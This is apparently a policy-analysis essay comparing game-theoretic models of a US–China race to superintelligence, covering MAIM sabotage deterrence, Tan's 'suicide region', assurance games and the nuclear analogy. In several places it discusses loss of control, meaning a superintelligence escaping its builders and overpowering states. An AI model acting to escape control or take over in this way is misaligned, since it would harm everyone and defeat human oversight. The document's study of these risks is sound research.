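The most serious RAND objection concerns mistakes. Each side would watch the other's projects with near paranoia, without knowing when the critical moment had come. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats from the original critique. States would also be under pressure to hurry, because one that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to prevent the strike. Schelling thought the worst kind of confrontation was one in which the quicker side wins.

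Under Schelling's rule for surprise attack, a government weighs the loss from striking by mistake against the loss from waiting by mistake. If the two losses are equal, it strikes once it thinks its rival's success is more likely than not. If waiting by mistake is ten times as bad, it strikes once the probability reaches about 9 per cent. The premise that a rival's superintelligence would be a catastrophe therefore makes the threat of sabotage believable, but also makes a government more likely to act on a false alarm. The ladder limits the damage, since a needless act of covert sabotage does far less harm than a needless missile strike. But this lower harm means governments will act on even weaker evidence, and they should expect frequent sabotage of the kind seen in the tabletop exercises.

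Hendrycks and Khoja do not deny any of this, but they say that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist if nobody had proposed MAIM. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would still push frightened states towards early attacks, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war to waiting. MAIM's escalation ladder, talks and inspections are meant to bring some order to threats that states will make anyway. States need a strong motive to accept inspections in particular, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that mutual vulnerability could supply it.

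This reply is right that states would not ignore a rival's approaching dominance, even if strategists stopped talking about sabotage. But it does not justify the rule against hardening, which is a choice. In the nuclear balance, cities were exposed but the retaliatory weapons were safe. A frontier AI project is in some ways like a city, because it is a valuable hostage. If the premises of MAIM are right, however, it is also like an unfinished weapon that could win the contest outright, and leaving such a weapon exposed invites attack. Mazarr accordingly writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence.

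Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect their infrastructure and societies well enough to withstand an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue for resilience and for developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a secretive and heavily protected race as the worst outcome, because rivals who can neither see nor reach a project have the most reason to panic.

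The disagreement is largely about how AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If so, a resilient state can withstand a rival's temporary lead and catch up, and threats of sabotage add risk for little benefit. But if automated AI research can turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage, resilience may not be enough, and a state that has promised not to interfere will have given up its main way of preventing its own defeat.

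## The case that a shared catastrophe does not deter a race

MAIM relies on rivals to stop each other's projects. States might also hold back on their own, because a superintelligence that escaped control would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. Fear of a common disaster helped keep the nuclear powers from war. But David Tan, who teaches finance at the American University of the Middle East in Kuwait, argued in *The Suicide Region* (2025) that a catastrophe that would hit both sides equally gives neither a reason to wait, however large it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) revised the model and worked out the remedies in more detail. Tan writes of "artificial general intelligence" but means AI that far surpasses people, which other authors call superintelligence.

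The argument starts from real options theory in finance, which treats an irreversible investment as an option that the investor can use now or keep for later. The more uncertain the result and the costlier a mistake, the more an investor gains by waiting to learn more. Even firms racing for the same patent may all hold back. But a firm that fails loses only what it invested, and a competitor that waited loses nothing. If a superintelligence gets out of control, the state that waited suffers as much as the state that deployed it, so waiting does not protect it.

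### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan's model has two states that are about to be able to deploy a superintelligence. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of the prize if the system is safe.
- *S* is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.
- *π* is the chance that the system is safe.
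- *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each state.
- *I* is the leader's investment.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. Both include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels when the two payoffs are set equal, leaving (1 − 2*S*)*πV* = *I*. A state therefore does better to lead whenever the prize, *V*, is worth more than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). Tan calls this value the preemption threshold, and it does not depend on the size of the catastrophic loss, *D*.

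Suppose that *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5, *D* is 1,000 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. (Tan thinks *S* would be close to zero, but others dispute this.) The preemption threshold is then 20. If the prize is worth 500, the leader expects to gain 250 from it and lose 500 through catastrophe, which leaves −260 after subtracting *I*. The follower expects −500. Both expect large losses, but leading is better by 240. If *D* doubles to 2,000, the leader expects −760 and the follower −1,000, so leading is still better by 240.

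Tan compares this with a survival threshold, the value of the prize above which the leader expects a net gain despite the risk of catastrophe. It is (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which is 1,020 in the example and rises to 2,020 when *D* doubles. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in this region deploys a system that it expects to do it more harm than good, because it expects even more harm if its rival deploys. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region because it raises the survival threshold but leaves the preemption threshold at 20.

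Tan's formal propositions contain two errors, neither of which affects the argument. Proposition 3, which states this result, has a sign error. It has the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold growing with *D*, but the subtraction should be reversed. Proposition 2 wrongly includes *V* in the condition for the region to exist. When *S* is 0, any positive *D* is enough for it to exist.

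The model has an extreme implication that Tan does not draw out. With a prize of 500 and an investment of 10, leading is better than following as long as *π* is above 0.02, so a government would deploy a system that it thought had a 97 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. It is hard to imagine one doing so. The model allows it because it assumes that if this state waits, its rival is certain to deploy a system that is just as dangerous. Tan defends the assumption on the ground that the model covers a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, and a gamble worth −260 would be plainly foolish.

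Tan's model uses the language of options, but it doesn't put a value on waiting either. Tan derives both thresholds from a single comparison at the end of the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can pause and resume at any time while safety research catches up. They find the opposite result, that a high enough risk of shared disaster rules out perpetual racing.

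On the other hand, Tan's formula leaves out the harm of being dominated, which would give states even more reason to race. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but the follower's payoff only reflects a missing share of the prize. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes the rivalry directly in what each state values, which is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any pause for safety therefore makes a state less secure, and both states cut safety to the minimum. But this follows almost immediately from leaving the catastrophe out of what the states value. Tan's result is more surprising because the states in that model race even though they fear the catastrophe.

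### Why the same cost deters a nuclear attack

Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, *π* is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before the rival can retaliate, *V* is the gain from destroying it, and *D* is the harm from retaliation. The payoff from acting first has the same form as before. But a state that waits stays at peace, so its payoff is 0, and *D* appears only in the payoff from striking and doesn't cancel out. Here are the two cases with a prize of 500 and the other numbers unchanged.

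| | *D* = 1,000 | *D* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from acting first, in either case | −260 | −760 |
| Payoff from waiting in the AI race | −500 | −1,000 |
| Payoff from waiting in the nuclear standoff | 0 | 0 |
| Prize that would justify acting first in the AI race | 20 | 20 |
| Prize that would justify acting first in the nuclear standoff | 1,020 | 2,020 |

A second-strike capability raises the nuclear threshold further because it reduces the chance that a first strike succeeds. If that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the prize has to be worth 9,100 instead of 1,020. Tan concluded in a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that mutual destruction no longer deters in an AI race and has become "merely a baseline condition".

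Tan's contrast between nuclear and AI powers depends entirely on the payoff to waiting. Tan assumes that the nuclear power's rival will stay quiet, while the AI power's rival is about to deploy. But nuclear states have not always been able to wait safely. In Schelling's game of surprise attack, waiting was dangerous for a government with vulnerable forces.

Cancellation alone is not enough to start a race. In the version of that game with secure second strikes, the loss from being attacked also cancelled, but governments still preferred to wait because they had nothing to win by striking. States in Tan's model race because they expect the rival to deploy and because they believe deploying first gives them a chance at an enormous prize. Without the first belief, the loss from catastrophe might not cancel, and without the second, states would have little reason to race.

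### A risk that one side cannot end

Schelling's brinkmanship also involves a shared disaster, and in his theory the danger pushes both sides to settle. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who apply the theory to the Cuban missile crisis, explain that a careful strategist keeps threats small because they can fail or go off by accident. If a threat were certain to work, it could be of any size, since nobody would have to carry it out.

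Shared risk puts pressure on states in a nuclear crisis because either side can reduce it by backing down. In Schelling's example, one person rocks a rowing boat to make the other row, and the other can stop the rocking by rowing. Similarly, when Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba, the risk of war over them largely ended. In an AI race, both states create the risk. A state that withdraws gives up the prize without becoming safe, because its rival may carry on.

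Tan's model probably overstates this, because in it a state that waits does not reduce the danger at all. Suppose instead that each of two projects has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every month. If both continue for a year, the total risk is about 21 per cent. If one stops at the start, it is about 11 per cent. Stopping nearly halves the risk, but the state that stops gives up its whole chance of winning, while its rival gets the same reduction in risk without giving up anything. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds something similar in a model of three AI companies. When one company adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only part of the way to that pace.

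A state could promise to stop its own project if its rival stops too. The rival could then end the danger by giving way, as it could in a nuclear crisis. This would restore the element of brinkmanship that is otherwise missing. Schelling thought every threat needs such a promise, but it is useful only if the rival believes it.

A state that cannot end the danger by backing down might also try to end it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from almost the same premise as Tan but concludes that states will turn to sabotage. Tan's states can only deploy or wait. If one of them could reliably disable the rival's project and then hold back itself, it would do better in the example than by leading, as long as the sabotage reduced its payoff by less than 260. With *D* at 2,000, that limit would rise to 760. A worse catastrophe therefore does change behaviour once sabotage is possible, by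 making states more willing to attack each other.

### Why the most worried side may race hardest

So far both states have been equally likely to build a safe system. Tan then supposes that a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, so that *π*_self, the chance it gives its own system of being safe, is higher than *π*_rival, the chance it gives the rival's. With *S* at 0, the advantage of leading over following is now *π*_self*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*_self − *π*_rival). The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the harm a state expects to prevent by deploying before a rival it considers more careless.

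If a state thinks it is more likely to succeed than its rival, the catastrophe no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to race. Suppose the state puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and the rival's at 0.4. The premium on deploying first is then 100 when *D* is 1,000 and 200 when *D* is 2,000. Either is enough to make the state deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. When *D* is 1,000, a difference of one percentage point would cover the investment of 10. A government therefore has a stronger motive to hurry than its rival if it fears catastrophe more and is also confident in its own engineers. Both governments may believe their own engineers are more likely to succeed, though they cannot both be right.

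Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for being at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. People who trust their own company more than its competitors have a reason to deploy before a careless rival, but this saviour premium doesn't give them a reason to prefer a race over a slowdown that also binds the rival. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of frontier AI, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support.

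The same logic applies to fears about what a rival would do with a system it controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to stay ahead of China, feared among other things that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that this fear is reasonable but objects that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. It adds that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war. Both objections reduce the premium, because they suggest that winning is less safe than the would-be saviour believes.

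Tan's formula can also give the opposite result. A state that thinks its rival's system would be safer has a reason to wait, and that reason gets stronger as *D* grows. If the state gives itself a 0.4 chance of success and the rival 0.5, the prize has to be worth 275 to justify leading when *D* is 1,000, and 525 when *D* is 2,000. With a prize of 500, doubling the catastrophe would therefore stop it from racing. Few governments have that much confidence in their rivals, but a rival that is a year behind would have another year for safety research before it could deploy, which alone might make its system safer.

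Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not be enough to make governments stop racing, though many people expect it to be. If both sides conclude that *D* is larger, the preemption threshold does not change, and if each side blames the other's carelessness, the saviour premium grows. A disaster could also make both sides less confident that their systems are safe, which would raise the threshold, but slowly. If *π* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold would rise from 20 to 100, still far below a prize of 500. Tan allows that a severe enough warning could lead governments to change the payoffs.

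### Changing the payoffs

Liability is one way to change them. A developer would have to put up money before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty cannot depend on a catastrophe occurring, since there might be nobody left to collect it. Because only the leader pays, the penalty does not cancel out. Tan calculates that it should be 2*D*, the combined loss of both states. In the example, this raises the preemption threshold from 20 to 2,020, which is also the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for the two states together.

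The formula behind this rule charges the leader only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Under Tan's actual proposal, the leader loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment. Because that penalty is certain, it can be smaller, and a deposit of 1,000 would have the same effect as one of 2,000 under the formula. But as Tan concedes, nobody could post a deposit equal to the cost of a global catastrophe, and the scheme is better suited to disasters that people would survive. A partial deposit would still make developers more cautious.

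*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a private penalty. In each round, paired participants chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe moves. They were more influenced by whether their opponent had just made one, and those who fell behind tended to take more risks. This is weak evidence that liability may not deter unsafe development, because the game was played for small stakes and a company might respond differently to the loss of billions.

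The larger difficulty with liability is that no authority can impose it on both governments. Washington and Beijing can each impose it on their own companies, but if only one does, its companies slow down and the other side gains.

Monitoring could remove some of the pressure. If a state can see that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, it can spend that time on safety. But near the end of the race, monitoring may add pressure, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, modelled on the "windfall clause", a proposal for redistributing extraordinary profits from AI.

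Prize-sharing addresses the motive for racing, but the follower's share has to be very large, about 49.5 per cent by Tan's formula in the example. Smaller shares have little effect. A quarter share raises the preemption threshold only from 20 to 40, and a two-fifths share raises it to 100. The leader still gets more than the follower, and the difference is worth racing for unless it is smaller than the cost of the investment. A winner would have to hand over nearly half of its gains when nobody could force it to, and military dominance, unlike money, can't be divided in this way.

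Gan's model gives some support to the idea that the prize matters most. The companies in it respond to danger, but each counts only its own share of the harm. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 per cent of the gap if this is done before making each company count the harm to the others. When the results are averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent. These numbers partly reflect Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research.

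In the same model, companies also slow to the common pace if they all publish their findings at once, because none can then get ahead. Publication might be easier to arrange than a treaty on future profits, but between the United States and China it would mean giving a military rival the technology both are racing for. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is much weaker. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

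## The case that restraint can be in each state's own interest

Liability and prize-sharing would change what states gain from racing. Some researchers think the payoffs already favour holding back, provided each state expects the other to do the same. In their view, the race is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement could work without dividing the prize.

### Turning the argument for racing against itself

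In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and the second is that governments know this and care above all about their own security. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect three dangers from a race: war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

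War is likely because China would want to stop an American project before it succeeded, which is also why MAIM's supporters expect sabotage. Katzke and Futerman see only three cases in which China wouldn't try. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but that is hard when it needs enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't help much either, because keeping Chinese spies from stealing the models would protect the American lead but give China more reason to use force.

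The argument about control starts from the claim that a decisive advantage has to appear quickly, because rivals would copy or block slow progress. But a sudden jump leaves developers little time to check that their methods of control still work on a far more capable system. If those methods fail, the system could threaten the state that built it, since a system strong enough to defeat every foreign army could also defeat that state's army.

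Even a system that stayed under control would give enormous power to the few people who commanded it. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race but a weaker one for leaders, who may expect to hold the power themselves. War and loss of control threaten leaders in both countries more directly.

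Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two, apparently by mistake.) If the rival holds back with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Restraint is better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so with payoffs like these, states could accept quite poor verification.

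In another of their examples, restraint requires far more trust. The United States is 90 per cent confident that it could control a superintelligence, sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. It builds, because building carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 per cent chance. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Both examples are assurance games, but the confidence in the rival needed for restraint rises from 11 per cent in the first to 90 per cent in the second. States may therefore not hold back even if the race is an assurance game.

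### When mutual restraint becomes stable

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is one game and when it is the other. In their model, two countries develop human-level AI, each at either a normal pace or a faster pace with less attention to risk. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

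If the rival holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c*, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium if it is smaller. With invented figures of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the gain is 24. Mutual restraint is then stable if *c* is above 24, even though the winner gets 80 more than the loser, because accelerating only improves a country's odds of winning.

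If the rival accelerates, *c* no longer affects the country's choice, because the country incurs it either way. It does better to accelerate too, however large the danger. Tan's argument that catastrophe does not deter is based on this cancellation. The best response to a racing rival is the same in both models, but Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that might hold back, and in that case the danger does deter the country from accelerating.

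*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same result more simply. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get 0. A state that builds one alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is *n* times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse on average than holding back when the risk of catastrophe is above 1/(*n* + 1). That threshold is 10 per cent if *n* is 9 and 1 per cent if *n* is 99. The harm of losing to the rival isn't in the formula because a rival that isn't building can't win. Fear of losing therefore gives a state a reason to race only if it suspects that its rival will build too.

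The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%. By the essay's formula, deterrence requires a risk of at least 50% only if the catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good. Ash's comparison with nuclear weapons is stronger. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, so it can hold back and still retaliate. A country that has not built a superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds one that works. This makes the AI race closer to the version of Schelling's surprise-attack game in which both sides' forces are vulnerable and moderate fear is enough to end the peace.

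Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until human-level AI arrives. Restraint can then be stable even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, if caution brings greater benefits in the meantime. If the gain from accelerating exceeds *c* by 10 and the technology has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, a cautious country has to gain at least 1.1 more per round than it would by accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to gain at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when the technology is close. Caution also may not bring greater benefits in the meantime, because companies that move fast win customers and investment.

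The threat of retaliation can help sustain restraint. If each country is ready to accelerate permanently once it detects the other accelerating, restraint can last as long as mutual caution benefits each country more per round than mutual racing and the technology is not too near. This depends on each country being able to detect the other's acceleration. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, similarly finds that including risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

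### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the most detailed account of when restraint is stable. They model two superpowers, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose to race or to pause. The result depends on four quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 when the two are level.
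- *W* is the winner's advantage. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- *C* is what an uncontrolled superintelligence would cost each state, compared with the value of a safe win. At *C* = 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the gap and the choice to race affect who wins.

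In this model, a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses runs no such risk. But racing is faster, and when the two sides are level and σ is 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Pauses are temporary, so if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds a superintelligence, but safely.

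Depending on these quantities, the states are in one of four worlds:

- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.
- In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable, as in any assurance game.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner can afford to be careful, and its care gives the laggard a chance to overtake.
- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause.

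Two thresholds in the paper's appendix decide which world applies. Let *P* be the frontrunner's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, *s* the chance that racing ends safely (0.85), and *B* the boost from racing, (1 − *s*)/σ. The laggard will join a pause if *C* is at least *W*(1 − e^−*B*)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1. The frontrunner will pause even while the laggard races if *C* is at least *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1. The result is Preemption if *C* is below both thresholds, Safe Harmony if it is above both, Trust if it is above only the laggard's, and Subversion if it is above only the frontrunner's. Here are the values of *C* that lead to each world when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

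| Frontrunner's chance of winning (*P*) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 70% | below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | never | above 4.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Roussel and colleagues regard near-parity as the most dangerous case because the temptation to cut corners is strongest then. A more exact reason is that pausing while a rival races reduces a level state's chance of winning more than a frontrunner's. The level state's chance falls from 50 to 18 per cent, while a frontrunner's falls from 90 to 67 per cent. A mutual race between level rivals can therefore continue until losing control is 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, whereas the frontrunner stops racing once losing control is as bad as winning is good.

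But evenly matched rivals can also agree most easily. Mutual restraint becomes stable between them at a *C* of 1.6, compared with 3.7 when the frontrunner's chance of winning is 90 per cent. A laggard that far behind has little hope of winning unless it races, while an evenly matched rival that joins a pause keeps an even chance. Two equal powers are therefore the most likely to be stuck in a race both would prefer to leave. The United States and China are roughly in that position if China is only months behind.

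A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, Trust between level rivals begins at 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 5.9. If σ rises to 0.2 instead, Trust again begins at 0.8, but Safe Harmony begins at only 2.2, because racing then brings little advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But one side always wins in their equations, so σ measures the role of luck.

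The thresholds also depend on what the states agree to. Level rivals accept a pause at a *C* of 1.6 partly because each still has an even chance of a safe win later, which a permanent ban would rule out. By the formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a ban would hold at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe only if catastrophe were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. A pause is easier to accept, but the model assumes that the states will not start racing when it ends.

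### Adding restraint to the preemption model

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, not a race already under way. None of these papers compares the two views using the same numbers, so the following calculation is new. It uses the earlier example of Tan's model, with a prize of 500 and a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe, and adds the outcome that Tan leaves out, in which neither state deploys and both get 0. If both try to deploy, each has a 50% chance of deploying first.

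| This state's choice | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −500 |
| Deploy | −260 | −380 |
| Wait, catastrophe doubled | 0 | −1,000 |
| Deploy, catastrophe doubled | −760 | −880 |

This is an assurance game. If the rival deploys with probability *q*, the expected payoff from waiting is −500*q*, and the expected payoff from deploying is −260(1 − *q*) − 380*q*, or −260 − 120*q*. Waiting is better as long as *q* is below 260/380, or about 68 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000, the threshold rises to 760/880, or about 86 per cent. So a larger catastrophe does deter deployment once mutual restraint is possible, because a state will wait even when it thinks its rival is more likely to deploy.

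Tan's result is the special case in which *q* is 100 per cent. A state that is certain its rival will deploy gains 120 by trying to deploy as well, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan's "suicide region", the range of prizes for which states race even though they expect to end up worse off, is also the range in which mutual restraint is stable. With a catastrophe of 1,000, this range runs from 20 to 1,020. Between 1,020 and 2,020, the prize is large enough that a state would race even if its rival waited, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Doubling the catastrophe raises the top of the suicide region to 2,020, so mutual restraint can remain stable for larger prizes.

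The 68 per cent threshold probably makes restraint look too easy, because Tan's model leaves out the harm of being dominated. If that harm is 500, waiting is better only while *q* is below about 51 per cent. Restraint also has to last, and a rival with a 10 per cent chance of deploying each year has a 69 per cent chance of doing so within eleven years. A state can reconsider every year, but it may learn of its rival's deployment too late.

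Progress on safety can also undermine restraint. If the chance that the system is safe rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a state that deploys while its rival waits expects to gain 40. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, even though the risk of catastrophe is still 30 per cent. Restraint is most stable when the technology looks very dangerous, and it may break down when research has reduced the danger without eliminating it.

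### What governments believe about each other

If the dispute is about how likely the rival is to race, evidence about China matters more than another model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (the risks are losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI) finds little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and companies connected with the United States. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

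This makes Tan's assumption that a race is certain look too strong. But public behaviour is limited evidence about a secret project, and expecting a race can help cause one. If Washington races because it expects Beijing to, Beijing has a reason to start. In an assurance game, exaggerating the rival's ambitions can therefore be as harmful as ignoring them.

Restraint also requires both governments to believe in the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess it the same way, but admit that they may not. Suppose that one government in the calculation above thinks a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. It expects to gain 340 by deploying while its rival waits, so no assurance from the rival will stop it. If the more fearful government knows this, it loses its own reason to wait, and the race restarts.

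Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about AI risks is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. They also cite Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, but Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in 2025. *The Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and sees little concern in his administration about whether a superintelligence would be under control. It also suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war but also less likely to accept limits on their own projects.

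The evidence from company leaders is stronger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the risk of AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. That is enough to make restraint stable if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. But governments would have to make the agreement. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, which the essay rightly treats with caution as evidence of Chinese policy.

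The 15 per cent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median estimates of the chance of extinction were around 5 per cent. The surveys measure opinion about an untested technology, and none measured the extra danger from racing. However, the model's main result doesn't depend heavily on the figure. If the risk is 5 per cent, mutual restraint between level rivals becomes stable at a *C* of 2.9 instead of 1.6, so losing control would have to be about three times as bad as winning is good. Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction would probably consider it worse than that.

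The assumption of two players is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues justify it by the concentration of chips and talent, but they expect, based on earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that more players would make restraint harder. *The Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards human-level AI. Few of them could compete at the frontier today, but cheaper computing and better algorithms may let more of them do so, and the least cautious project could then decide the outcome for everyone. A state facing one rival with a 10 per cent chance of deploying can wait at little risk. If it faces eleven such rivals deciding independently, the chance that at least one will deploy is 69 per cent.

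## The case that AI has too many actors and too many kinds of risk for a nuclear-style balance

The models in the last two sections have two or three players, each deciding how fast to build a single system. Critics of the nuclear comparison think these models leave out most of the danger. Companies build AI and the public uses it, and serious harm could come from a criminal, a small group or an accident. A threat that restrained both the US and Chinese governments might not affect any of these.

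*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most researchers who consider the question think competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though there may be an arms race in its military uses. They also point out that AI is software, it develops unusually fast, private companies lead the work, and no event like Hiroshima has given governments a common view of the danger.

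### A technology with no obvious line to draw

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) concentrate on three differences between nuclear technology and AI, one of which is scope. The most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb, and nuclear power provides less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, are not weapons.

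Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments can withhold both. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. A finished model is also a file that people can copy as often as they like.

Finally, a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even one crude bomb changes how others treat it, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception but regard it as an unproven idea.

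This last difference causes the most difficulty for deterrence, because a threat needs a line that both sides recognise. Any use of a nuclear weapon crosses such a line, but no such line separates an AI model from a successor that is slightly better at programming. A government that objects to one small improvement therefore has to explain why it tolerated the earlier ones.

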